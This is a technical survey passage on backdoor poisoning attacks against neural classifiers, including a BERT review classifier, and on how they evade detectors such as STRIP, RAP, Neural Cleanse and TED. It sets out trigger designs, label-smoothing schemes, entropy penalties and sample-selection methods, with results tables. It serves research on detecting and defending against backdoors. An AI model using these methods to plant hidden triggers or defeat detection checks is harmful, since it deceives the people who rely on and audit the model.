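A misclassification requires only that the target class has the highest probability. With ten classes, a probability just above 0.1 is enough if the other nine share the rest almost equally.

In *Confidence Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues argue that an effective attack usually needs high confidence on the poisoned training samples. Their theorem gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't establish this. Their measurements don't establish it either, because every poisoned sample in the attacks they measured has the target label. With these labels, the cross-entropy loss pushes confidence towards 1 whether or not the attack needs it.

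The evaluation of DTInspector, a backdoor detector, included an attacker who tried to lower the confidence but could change only the poisoning rate, not the labels. At a 50% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, clean accuracy fell from about 85% to 80%, and DTInspector still found the backdoor. So the evidence shows only that successful ordinary attacks usually come with high confidence.

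### Relabelling only some of the triggered images

Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) lower confidence on triggered inputs by mixing the labels of the poisoned images (*Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack*, also listed as "Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors"). The attacker puts the trigger on every poisoned image but changes the label to the target class only with probability p, and otherwise keeps the true label.

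This works for the same reason as the undetectable trigger on cats described earlier. If 60% of triggered cats are labelled "deer" and 40% "cat", the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network gives "deer" a probability of 0.6 and "cat" 0.4. Unless it memorises the individual labels, the network still predicts "deer", but with a margin of only ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

An image that already looks a little like the target class needs less help. Let α be the probability of the target class for the image without the trigger, and β the expected probability with it. Then

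β = α + (1 − α)p

Suppose an image belongs to the target class with probability α, and if it doesn't, the attacker changes its label to the target class with probability p. The image then has the target label with probability β = α + (1 − α)p, so the attacker can reach a chosen β by setting p = (β − α)/(1 − α). For β = 0.6, p is 0.6 for an image that looks nothing like the target class (α ≈ 0) and 0.2 for a borderline image with α = 0.5. The attacker estimates α with a classifier trained on clean data, then sets β to that classifier's highest class probability for the image plus 0.1, up to a limit of 0.6.

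The target class needs more than half of the probability here, because triggered cat images that don't receive the target label all keep the label "cat". In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each trigger appeared on 1% of the training images, or about 50 per class. With p = 0.6, there is about a 6% chance that fewer than half of the 50 images in a given class receive the target label.

### Stacking several triggers

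Peng and colleagues' remedy is to plant several triggers for the same target class, each on its own random selection of images, and to put more than one on an image at test time. For k triggers, their second theorem gives an expected probability of

α + (1 − α)[1 − (1 − p)^k]

With α = 0 and p = 0.6, the confidence is 0.60 for one trigger, 0.84 for two, about 0.94 for three and 0.97 for four. An attacker can thus adjust the confidence after the victim has trained the model, by changing the number of triggers in the input.

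The theorem treats each trigger as a separate chance of changing the label. The attacker would label images with several triggers this way, but the training set contains hardly any of them. If two triggers are each added to a random 1% of 50,000 images, only about five images get both. A network that simply added the triggers' effects on its logits would approach certainty with fewer triggers than the theorem predicts. Suppose a clean cat image has a logit margin of 4 for "cat" over "deer", and one trigger turns this into a margin of 0.41 for "deer". A second trigger with the same effect would raise the "deer" margin to 4.8, giving "deer" a probability of 0.99 instead of the theorem's 0.84.

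In the experiments, one trigger gave the target class an average probability of about 0.5, and both this probability and the attack success rate generally rose with the number of triggers. Two triggers were usually enough to reach a success rate that Peng and colleagues consider acceptable. The ordinary attack used one trigger on 4% of the training images, so both attacks poisoned the same number of images. In the table below, each cell gives the ordinary attack first and the label-smoothed attack second. The success rates are for all four triggers together, and STRIP had a false rejection rate of 1%.

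| Data set and trigger | Attack success | Missed by STRIP | Neural Cleanse anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | 100%, 100% | 0%, 99.6% | 2.20, 1.73 |
| MNIST, wave (SIG) | 100%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 1.87, 1.19 |
| MNIST, warp | 99.0%, 100% | 1.8%, 100% | 1.57, 1.26 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 99.9%, 98.8% | 97.1%, 100% | 5.75, 3.93 |
| CIFAR-10, wave | 100%, 94.3% | 100%, 98.7% | 1.63, 1.12 |
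| CIFAR-10, warp | 99.4%, 100% | 97.0%, 99.7% | 0.84, 1.81 |
| GTSRB, patch | 100%, 100% | 0.2%, 98.9% | 5.94, 3.83 |
| GTSRB, wave | 99.4%, 98.6% | 82.5%, 100% | 2.67, 1.97 |
| GTSRB, warp | 99.6%, 99.6% | 68.0%, 100% | 2.98, 1.49 |
| CelebA (faces), patch | 100%, 100% | 0%, 98.8% | 4.77, 2.16 |
| CelebA, wave | 99.9%, 96.7% | 19.5%, 100% | 3.83, 1.07 |
| CelebA, warp | 99.9%, 99.8% | 27.8%, 100% | 1.15, 1.31 |

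STRIP fails against the label-smoothed attack on all four data sets. The CIFAR-10 results add little evidence, because STRIP also missed nearly all the ordinary triggers there. Many clean images had low entropy, which lowered the detection threshold. The paper also doesn't specify how many triggers were active during the STRIP test. If there was only one, some of the images STRIP missed may not have fooled the network.

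Neural Cleanse usually flags an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. At that threshold, it detects seven of the twelve ordinary attacks and three of the label-smoothed ones. Those three all use patch triggers, which it was designed to find.

Clean accuracy was never more than 0.6 points below that of the ordinary attack. The more serious drawback is that the attack works reliably only when the attacker displays two or more triggers.

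The poison also leaves traces. Of the 500 CIFAR-10 images with the square in the corner, about 300 are labelled "deer", whatever they show, and about 200 have their correct labels. The repeated square is suspicious by itself, even if, as Peng and colleagues argue, this mixture of labels makes it harder to connect the square with the target class. There are also now four patterns to notice instead of one.

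A defender who searches for this poison among the samples with the lowest loss should have trouble finding it. If a network gives triggered cat images a probability of 0.6 for "deer" and 0.4 for "cat", its loss is 0.51 on those relabelled "deer" and 0.92 on those still labelled "cat", whereas the loss on most clean images eventually falls close to zero. Searching among the samples whose loss stays high might work better.

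### Spreading the label over every class

Two years earlier, *HaS-Nets* (Ali, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) had used labels that assign a probability to each class. Its low-confidence attack gives the target class a probability ε and divides the rest equally among the other classes. With ten classes and ε = 0.4, each of the other nine gets 0.067.

This target confidence is lower than Peng and colleagues' 0.6, but the target class's margin over the next class is more than four times as large, at ln(0.4/0.067) ≈ 1.79, because no other class has a high probability. The entropy is also much higher, at 2.87 bits compared with 0.97, which helps the attack evade a detector that looks for low entropy. But a good classifier would produce such high entropy on few clean images before any blending, so a detector that also flagged very high entropy might catch the attack.

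Ali and colleagues poisoned 600 CIFAR-10 images and used the same network as STRIP's designers. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time for values of ε above 0.3, but much less often at 0.2. They report 99% success against STRIP. Results against other defences were mixed:

- A detector that feeds specially optimised test patterns into a model and examines its outputs caught one of eight low-confidence models with ten patterns, and none with a single pattern.
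- Gradient shaping, which caps each training gradient and adds noise, held the ordinary attack to 10–20% success on a simple network for clothing images, while the low-confidence attack reached about 63%. On a convolutional network, the ordinary attack did better, because the noise had more effect on the smaller gradients of low-confidence labels.
- Februus, which finds the region that most influences a prediction and paints over it, still removed the trigger. To get past it, Ali and colleagues needed a second trigger that takes effect once Februus has removed the first.

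They also built a defence against their own attack, called HaS-Nets. After each pass through the training data, HaS-Nets trains briefly on a small trusted set and checks how the loss on every other sample changes. This training weakens the backdoor, so the loss on poisoned samples tends to rise, and HaS-Nets leaves out suspicious samples. The defence reduced attack success from over 90% to under 15%. The trusted set has to be between 2% and 15% of the size of the training set, which is a lot of data to check by hand.

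### Just enough doubt to hide a trigger

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *LSP Framework*, calculate how far confidence has to fall to defeat methods that reconstruct triggers. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a patch that minimises

cross-entropy loss for the target class + λ × patch size

A real trigger does well on both terms, because it is small and makes the network nearly certain. In a clean model, the search has to settle for a much larger patch. To hide the trigger, the attacker raises its cross-entropy loss until that cancels the advantage in size:

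cross-entropy loss ≥ λ × (patch size in a clean model − trigger size)

In one of their experiments, the sizes were 50.06 and 14.28. With λ = 0.001, the loss had to be at least 0.036, which means a confidence below about 0.965. With λ = 0.01, the loss had to be at least 0.345, which means a confidence of 0.71 or less. Neural Cleanse's reconstructions stopped working at roughly the predicted points.

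The attack, label smoothing poisoning, uses the same form of label as the low-confidence attack. When the trigger was a small square with random colours and positions on CIFAR-10, the labels gave the target class a probability of only 0.23. The attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for ordinary labels, and accuracy on clean inputs didn't fall. Across six attacks, the success rate fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

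Detection accuracy often fell close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. ABS, a detector that looks for neurons that switch the output to one class, fell from 91% to 66% accuracy when the trigger was a simple patch on clothing images. ExRay, a related method, fell from 97% to 56.5% when the trigger was a colour shift on traffic signs.

These results are the best evidence against the claim in *Confidence Matters* that a backdoor needs high confidence to work, since one trained towards a confidence of 0.23 worked almost every time. DTInspector would probably miss such a backdoor because it looks for the trigger among the 50 most confident samples of each class, which would hardly ever include samples poisoned with these labels.

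A defender could probably repair trigger reconstruction by replacing cross-entropy with a penalty that drops to zero once the target class has the highest score. The loss would then no longer penalize the true trigger for its low confidence. Li and colleagues did not test this change.

### Who can supply such labels

Label smoothing poisoning assumes an attacker who trains the model and can therefore use any labels. Ali and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who controls under 2% of the training data and doesn't know the network. However, the victim's training code still has to accept probabilities as labels, and Peng and colleagues avoided such labels for this reason.

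An attacker can imitate label probabilities by including copies of the same image with different labels. For ε = 0.4 and ten classes, the attacker would need 15 copies of each image, six with the target label and one for each of the other nine classes. A simple search for duplicates would find the copies and their conflicting labels.

Probabilities are more natural as labels in knowledge distillation, where one network learns from another's outputs. Dey and Islam point out that both distillation and crowdsourced annotation can give an outsider control over labels but not over images. Such an outsider can't add triggers to the training images, so the attacks above wouldn't work as described.

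FLIP, the label-only attack, avoids both restrictions. It first trains models on an ordinary backdoored data set and records how their weights change. Then it searches for label probabilities on clean images that would make a new model's weights change in the same way, and rounds them to single classes. Its goal is to plant a backdoor without changing the images, and the rounding discards the intermediate values that a low-confidence attack relies on.

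### Poisoning images near the decision boundary

An attacker who can give each image only one label can instead choose which images to poison. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2023) selects images whose true-class and target-class probabilities, according to a separate, cleanly trained model, are within ε of each other. With ε = 0.2, an image with probabilities of 0.50 for the true class and 0.35 for the target class qualifies, while one with 0.95 and 0.01 doesn't. The attacker then adds the trigger to the selected images and changes their labels as usual.

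In the linear model described earlier, a trigger has to outweigh the source content of every poisoned image, so a weaker trigger is enough if that content favours the true class only slightly. But at test time the same trigger has to work on ordinary images with much larger margins, so some attacks fail.

He and colleagues find a similar trade-off in a model with two disc-shaped classes of radius r and one poisoned point. Placing the point closer to the source class makes the attack more successful but the point easier to detect. They measure how much of an outlier the point is by its squared Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the target class. For large samples, this approaches 4d²/r², where d is the distance from the point to the centre of the target class, giving 9 at d = 1.5r and 36 at d = 3r.

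The next table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 0.2% of the images poisoned. Each cell gives the rate for randomly chosen images, then for images near the decision boundary. Spectral Signatures removes training samples with unusual internal features, and the two adaptive attacks include triggered images with correct labels.

| Attack | No defence | Spectral Signatures | STRIP | ABL | Neural Cleanse |
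|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9%, 93.6% | 0.5%, 20.2% | 0.4%, 23.7% | 16.8%, 31.3% | 1.1%, 24.6% |
| Blend | 89.7%, 86.5% | 43.7%, 55.7% | 54.7%, 60.6% | 57.2%, 65.7% | 82.5%, 81.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5%, 73.6% | 62.0%, 70.1% | 0.7%, 8.6% | 4.5%, 6.9% | 72.4%, 74.2% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5%, 95.1% | 93.1%, 93.7% | 21.3%, 29.8% | 5.2%, 8.7% | 2.2%, 14.3% |

Choosing boundary images lowers attack success by 2 to 6 points when there is no defence, and usually raises it by more than that when there is one. But the defences that worked well against random selection still stop most of the attacks. An attacker who could access only 1% of the training set, and poisoned a tenth of that, gained even less. BadNets' success against STRIP rose from 0.5% to 7.2%.

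The threshold of 0.2 corresponded to only about 100 images in CIFAR-10, so suitable images are scarce. With the number of poisoned images fixed at 50, a stricter threshold of 0.1 reduced success both with and without defences. He et al. report success rates rather than confidence on triggered inputs, so the table is only indirect evidence of a weaker trigger.

Choosing uncertain examples has the opposite effect in clean-label attacks. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* selects target-class texts that a separate model has trouble classifying, to make the backdoor stronger. As with Tsipras and colleagues' distorted images, the network relies more on the trigger when the content is weak. When labels are changed, the content conflicts with the trigger, so weak content leaves the trigger less to overcome.

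### Attacks and detectors since 2025

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, move images to the boundary instead of searching for images already there. They use a separate model to optimise a faint pattern until triggered images from all classes have similar internal features, in a sparsely populated region between the classes. A few poisoned samples are then enough to make the victim model assign that region to the target class. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, or five CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on convolutional networks. Accuracy fell slightly on CIFAR-10 but by 2 to 8 points on Tiny ImageNet.

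Attack success stayed above 85% after ABL, and IBD-PSC, the test that amplifies a network's parameters, typically caught fewer than 10% of triggered inputs. SCALE-UP caught more, which Feng and colleagues attribute to its aggressive settings. However, starting near the boundary doesn't guarantee low confidence after training, because the poisoned samples have ordinary single labels and training can still push the network towards certainty about them.

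*Diversity Matters* (2026) criticises selecting images by their individual scores, because the highest-ranked images may all be alike. Its method divides the images into as many groups as there are samples to poison and takes the most typical image from each. At very low poisoning rates, this gave an average success rate of 96.3% and beat six other selection methods on all three data sets, with both patch and blended triggers. The criticism could also apply to boundary sampling, since images near the boundary with "deer" may be mostly horses. But typical images are roughly the opposite of borderline ones, so an attacker may have to choose between making the trigger reliable and hiding it well.

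Mixed labels don't defeat every newer detector. *RPP* still caught most of the poison in the adaptive attack described earlier, which adds noisy triggered images with correct labels. In that attack, however, the exact trigger always comes with the target label, so the network can still become certain about it. The share of clean samples wrongly flagged rose from 6.8% with balanced classes to 26.4% under the most severe imbalance. There seems to be no published test of RPP or similar detectors against the original label-smoothed attack.

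Samples with wrong labels can also be hard to detect. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) describes an attack that changes only labels. The network was at least as confident in the poisoned samples as in many clean ones, and CleanLab, a common tool for finding mislabelled data, failed to isolate them. Training methods designed to tolerate random label errors didn't stop the attack, probably because its wrong labels follow a rule that the network can learn. Label-smoothed poison is easier to detect by confidence because its labels are partly random by design. Even a network that has learned the backdoor perfectly will give many of them a probability of only 0.4.

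## Can attacks be built to defeat perturbation tests?

Yes, attackers have defeated both STRIP, which blends images, and RAP, which adds a word to a text. They train the network on perturbed triggered inputs, penalise the difference between clean and triggered inputs during training, or use a trigger that perturbation destroys. Several of these attacks still leave a trace that a different test could detect.

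### Random labels for blended images

Gao and colleagues built an attack against their own test. They poisoned 600 CIFAR-10 images with the large pattern from their main experiments, then blended each one separately with ten random training images. They gave each of the 6,000 blends a random label and added them all to the training set. Images with the exact trigger still had the target label, while the labels on the blended images were spread about evenly across all the classes.

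The backdoor worked on 99.95% of triggered images, down from 100% without the blends, and clean accuracy fell from 87.34% to 86.61%. Under STRIP, clean and triggered images now had similar entropies, so no threshold could separate them.

However, the attack had the side effect of giving every clean image an entropy above 3.0 bits, compared with an average of 1.11 bits for the ordinary backdoor with the same trigger. The maximum for ten classes is 3.32 bits, and at 3.0 bits the most likely class has a probability of at most about 0.35.

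The entropy is so high because the blends have random labels. Cross-entropy loss on them is lowest when the network gives each class a probability of 0.1. The network could have learned to limit this output to blends that contain the trigger, but every blend in the training set contained it, so training never penalized the same output on clean blends. The simpler rule is to give every class equal probability whenever the input looks like two superimposed images, as every clean image does after STRIP blends it with another.

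A defender has to compute clean entropies anyway to set the threshold, so they would see the anomaly before any triggered image arrived. Gao and colleagues saw the same anomaly on traffic signs. The anomaly shows that something is wrong with the model, but STRIP still can't identify which inputs carry the trigger.

A more careful attacker could choose plausible labels instead of random ones. If a clean network gives a blend a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", the attacker could label it "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" the rest. Gao and colleagues didn't try this. The attack on SCALE-UP described earlier is closer to this approach, since it used the original labels for brightened triggered images.

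*Low-ASR Backdoors* also uses original labels, but on unperturbed triggered images. The attacker plants an ordinary backdoor, then trains the network on these images until the attack success rate falls into a chosen low range. This weakened the signal for STRIP, Neural Cleanse and two other detectors. To compensate for the low success rate, the attacker keeps a copy of the model, tries many variants of an input on it, and submits only one that works. If each variant had an independent 10% chance of success, 20 variants would give an 88% chance of finding at least one that works.

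The paper also reports that gradient methods needed fewer steps to push triggered inputs into the target class on the backdoored model than on a clean one. The weakened backdoor therefore still helps an attacker, though an attacker willing to optimise every input can often fool a clean network too.

### Penalising the difference in entropy

In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) wanted the entropies of clean and triggered inputs to match each other and also to look normal. Their attacker runs code on the victim's machine, finds the network's weights in memory and overwrites some of them. In the STRIP experiment, they changed 1,000 adjacent weights in each layer of an MNIST network with about 3.3 million weights. The trigger was four bright pixels and the target class was 5.

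They first measured the mean μ₀ and spread σ₀ of the entropies of blended images in the original network. They then retrained the chosen weights with the loss

cross-entropy + (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀ + 0.5 (σ − σ₀)²/σ₀

where μ and σ are the mean and spread for the current batch of blends. Without the two penalties, the triggered entropies bunched up near zero. With them, the histograms for clean and triggered digits nearly coincided with the original ones.

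The penalties reduced clean accuracy from 99.12% to 97.36% and attack success from 99.97% to 95.16%. A loss of 1.76 points sounds small, but it triples the number of errors on clean digits, from 88 to 264 in every 10,000. An operator who keeps checking labelled samples could notice that. A test before delivery could not, because the attacker changes the weights afterwards. (Comparing the weights in memory with the original file would also reveal the change.)

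Costales and colleagues don't report a false acceptance rate, and matching the mean and standard deviation of clean inputs' entropy doesn't guarantee a low detection rate. On clean MNIST digits, Gao and colleagues measured a mean entropy of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074. If one in eight triggered digits had an entropy of zero and the rest had 0.224, both penalties in the loss would be almost zero, yet STRIP would catch the digits with zero entropy. The histograms look too similar for this to have happened on such a scale, but minimizing the loss doesn't prevent it.

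The penalties also don't measure whether the blends get the same label. A triggered digit's 100 blends could have a normal average entropy even if the network classified all of them as 5, so counting the predicted labels might still expose the attack. Costales and colleagues didn't report label counts.

### Teaching the network to react to an extra word

RAP flags a text if adding a specially trained word hardly lowers the probability of the protected class. Shaik, Ceron Viveros and Addluri (2022), in *Backdoor Attack against NLP models with Robustness-Aware Perturbation defense*, trained a backdoored network to react to extra words. They used BERT to classify film reviews, and their trigger was the words "friends", "weekend" and "store" appearing together. They labelled negative reviews with the trigger "positive". For every four of these, they added one negative review that contained both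 the trigger and an extra word, such as "terrible", and kept its label "negative".

The network learns that an extra word next to the trigger makes "positive" less likely. When RAP adds its own word to a triggered review, the probability of "positive" drops about as much as it would for a clean review, so RAP lets the review through.

| Attacker's extra word | Triggered reviews missed by RAP | Clean reviews wrongly flagged |
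|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 4.1% |
| "platform" | 95.23% | 4.9% |
| "highly recommended" | 70.3% | 4.03% |
| "terrible" | 95.9% | 4.74% |

The attackers didn't know which word RAP would use, and clean accuracy was 93% in all three attacks.

These figures are much weaker evidence than they look. The 16.5% in the first row is RAP's lowest miss rate in four runs without the extra training. Those runs differed only in how long each stage lasted, and in the other three RAP missed between 91.4% and 98% of triggered reviews, so it was already failing without the extra training. RAP's designers had measured a miss rate of 1.4% for a trigger sentence on film reviews. Shaik and colleagues also give no attack success rate. The false acceptance rate counts only triggered reviews that the network still labels positive, so it wouldn't show whether the extra training had damaged the backdoor.

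They suggest a second check that uses another word, trained to raise the probability of "positive" on clean reviews. The same word should lower that probability on a triggered review, because the network has learned to react to any addition. They didn't test this, and they note that a well-trained model leaves little room for an increase. A clean review at 0.98 can rise by at most 0.02. Measuring the change in the logits would avoid that ceiling.

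### Triggers that depend on the image

An attacker can also choose a trigger that stops working when STRIP blends the image, without manipulating the network's entropies directly. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) train a second network to generate a different trigger for each image. For about 10% of training images, they add the image's own trigger and change the label to the target. For another 10%, they add a trigger made for a different image and keep the correct label. This trains the classifier to predict the target label only when the trigger matches the image.

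Another loss term encourages the generator to produce different triggers for different images. Without it, the generator produced the same trigger every time, so the classifier was trained to assign both the true label and the target label to identical inputs. Its accuracy then fell to 10%.

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.32% of the time when each image carried its own trigger, but the network still correctly classified 88.16% of images carrying a trigger made for a different image. STRIP's blending creates a similar mismatch, because the trigger no longer fits the mixed content. Nguyen and Tran present a histogram in which the backdoored model's entropies under STRIP cover about the same range as a clean model's, but they don't report the values.

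The trigger does survive other disturbances. The paper presents the following CIFAR-10 results as a strength of the attack:

| Change to the image | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.65% | 99.32% |
| Light smoothing | 69.30% | 99.61% |
| Strong smoothing | 35.24% | 99.67% |
| Colour depth cut to one bit | 22.87% | 89.94% |

The same table also shows a difference that could help defenders. Strong smoothing leaves the predicted label unchanged for about 99% of triggered images but only 30% to 41% of clean ones. This is a clear difference, whereas STRIP does not separate the two groups, but a detector that relied on smoothing alone would raise far too many false alarms.

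The attacker can remove this difference too. In a second version, the target is always the class after the true one, so the network still has to recognise the original object. Attack success is 93.16% without smoothing and falls to 66.63% and 35.29% with smoothing, almost exactly as clean accuracy does.

Warped triggers rely on a similar mismatch. Nguyen and Tran train the network to respond only to one exact warp, and an input blended with an unwarped image no longer matches that warp. The STRIP entropies again appear only as histograms.

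Even so, the warp is not generally fragile. When Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, 96% still triggered the backdoor.

Li and colleagues study an attacker who can only add training data and who hides a short string in each image as faint noise. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of images from a 200-class subset of ImageNet and on all face images, and accuracy on clean images was less than a percentage point below a clean model's. When they gave each image the noise made for a different one, the attack still worked on 98.1% of face images but on only 23.3% of ImageNet images.

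On ImageNet, blending an image with another could defeat the trigger by changing the content the trigger has to match. That explanation hardly works for faces, because one face's trigger nearly always works on another face. Blending more likely defeats the trigger there by weakening the noise and covering it with another picture.

Li and colleagues plot higher STRIP entropies for their attack than for a patch or a blended trigger. They describe the score as the entropy of the average prediction, whereas Gao and colleagues average the entropies of the individual predictions, so the two papers' values aren't comparable.

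*Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses an even more delicate trigger. It changes each pixel value by at most 1 out of 255, so that nearly all the values become even when multiplied by a fixed factor and rounded. An extra branch in the network counts the even values and disrupts the output if there are enough of them. Blending two images completely scrambles the pattern. The attack makes the network's output wrong but doesn't steer it to a chosen class.

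### What the STRIP plots prove

Ma and colleagues tested STRIP on 20 images from a single class, with and without the trigger, and did the same for SCALE-UP. Their conclusion that STRIP fails is plausible because of how the trigger works, but 20 images add little evidence. Zero detections in 20 are compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 14%. Twenty clean images are also too few to set a threshold for a 1% false rejection rate, because each image is 5% of the sample.

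Many attack papers support the same claim with a plot. *SFIBA* (2025) infers "strong stealthiness" against STRIP from similar-looking entropy distributions on three data sets, and *3S-Attack* (2025) uses an entropy plot to argue that no reliable threshold exists. STRIP uses only the low end of the distribution, which is the hardest part to judge by eye. If a tenth of the triggered images had near-zero entropy and the rest matched the clean ones, the histograms would look much alike, but STRIP would still catch that tenth.

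A false acceptance rate at a stated false rejection rate would be much more informative. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports the equivalent for 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images. When STRIP wrongly flagged 10% of clean images, it caught 81.70% of triggered images for ordinary data poisoning and 89.25% for the paper's own attack. The paper also reports that detection falls sharply for blended, physical and filter triggers.

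A detector's settings also matter. Li and colleagues tuned the detector DF-TND to give it the best chance against their attack, but ran STRIP with its default settings. Blending images more lightly in STRIP might preserve more of a faint trigger, but it would also disturb clean images less, so testing is needed to show whether this would help the defender.

### Access, cost and remaining traces

The attacks differ most in the access they require. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 unless the table names another data set.

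| Attack | Access needed | Clean accuracy | Attack success | What may still reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels on blends | Training data | 87.34% → 86.61% | 100% → 99.95% | Clean entropies above 3 bits |
| Entropy penalties (MNIST) | Weights in memory | 99.12% → 97.36% | 99.97% → 95.16% | Extra errors, perhaps label counts |
| Extra words against RAP (film reviews) | Training | 93% | Not reported | A second trained word (untested) |
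| Input-aware triggers | Training | 94.65% | 99.32% | Labels that survive smoothing |
| Warped triggers | Training | 94.15% | 99.55% | SCALE-UP, dropout tests |
| Hidden-string noise (ImageNet subset) | Training data | 85.8% → 85.5% | 99.5% | SCALE-UP |

Fragile triggers look like the attacker's best option. They barely reduce accuracy or attack success, and they leave the entropies of clean inputs looking normal. The hidden-string attack also doesn't require control of training. But these triggers defeat STRIP because blending happens to break them, and a different perturbation may not. An attacker could in principle adapt the entropy penalties to target any score they can compute, but accuracy would drop noticeably.

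### Hiding, randomising and combining tests

Keeping the details of one perturbation secret seems to offer little protection. STRIP chooses the images it blends with each input at random, but attackers train on random blends of their own. RAP's perturbation word was also secret, but the attack trained with "platform" worked when the defense used neutral, positive or negative words.

Hiding which kind of perturbation the defender uses should work better. Suppose a defender has five tests and picks one at random for each input, and the attacker has prepared for four of them. If the fifth test always detects triggered inputs, each one has a 20% chance of being caught, and ten have an 89% chance of causing at least one alarm. Random selection therefore helps much more against an attacker who needs the backdoor repeatedly than against one who needs it once.

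An attacker could try to make the trigger fragile to every kind of disturbance. That might suit an attacker who submits image files directly, but a physical trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign, has to survive changes of light, distance and camera.

A defender can also run several tests on every input. If two tests each wrongly flag 1% of clean inputs, rejecting every input that either one flags will wrongly reject at most 2%, and the attack has to pass both. But the second test has to work on the type of data being checked. *STEP* (2026) compared detectors on a speaker-recognition network with seven audio backdoors. STRIP had AUROCs of 99.97% and 100% for two triggers that simply add a sound to the recording. SCALE-UP averaged 50.01% over all seven, which is no better than guessing, so adding it to STRIP there would only add false alarms. According to the paper, making a recording louder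 doesn't amplify the trigger the way brightening an image does in many image models.

TeCo, another detector, works mainly by applying noise, blur, compression and other corruptions and looking for inputs that withstand some much better than others. *Poisoning the Pixels* describes such uneven robustness as typical of triggers. The input-aware trigger fits that description because it survives smoothing but not blending. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TED-LaST*, warn that an attacker can evade TeCo too, by making the model respond consistently as the corruption gets stronger.

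Defenders can also add a test of the network's internal representations. *When the World Lies* (2026) attacks world models, which predict how a robot's surroundings will change so that a planner can choose actions. Its backdoor sends every triggered observation to the same point in the model's internal representation. The paper points out that a defender who knows this could blend the observation as STRIP does but compare the internal representations instead of the planner's actions. The training that makes the backdoor reliable also keeps those representations stable, and the check takes less computation because it never runs the planner.

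Mo and colleagues rely on internal representations as well. Their starting point was TED, which *TED++* ranks among the most effective recent defences. At each layer, TED ranks how close an input's activations are to those of its predicted class, then looks for inputs with an unusual path through the network. Mo and colleagues defeated it by combining three tricks:

- They gave some triggered images their correct labels.
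- They trained with only part of the trigger, such as two patches out of four, and used the whole trigger in the attack.
- They made the same trigger lead to different target classes, depending on the source class or on properties of the trigger such as its size.

Their improved detector, TED-LaST, compares inputs class by class and gives more weight to the layers that separate them best. In 2025 they reported precision above 90% and an F1 score above 85% against all the adaptive attacks they tried, on three image data sets. These attacks change only the training images and labels. An attacker who controls training could also penalise TED-LaST's score, as others have done with STRIP's entropies and MM-BD's margins.
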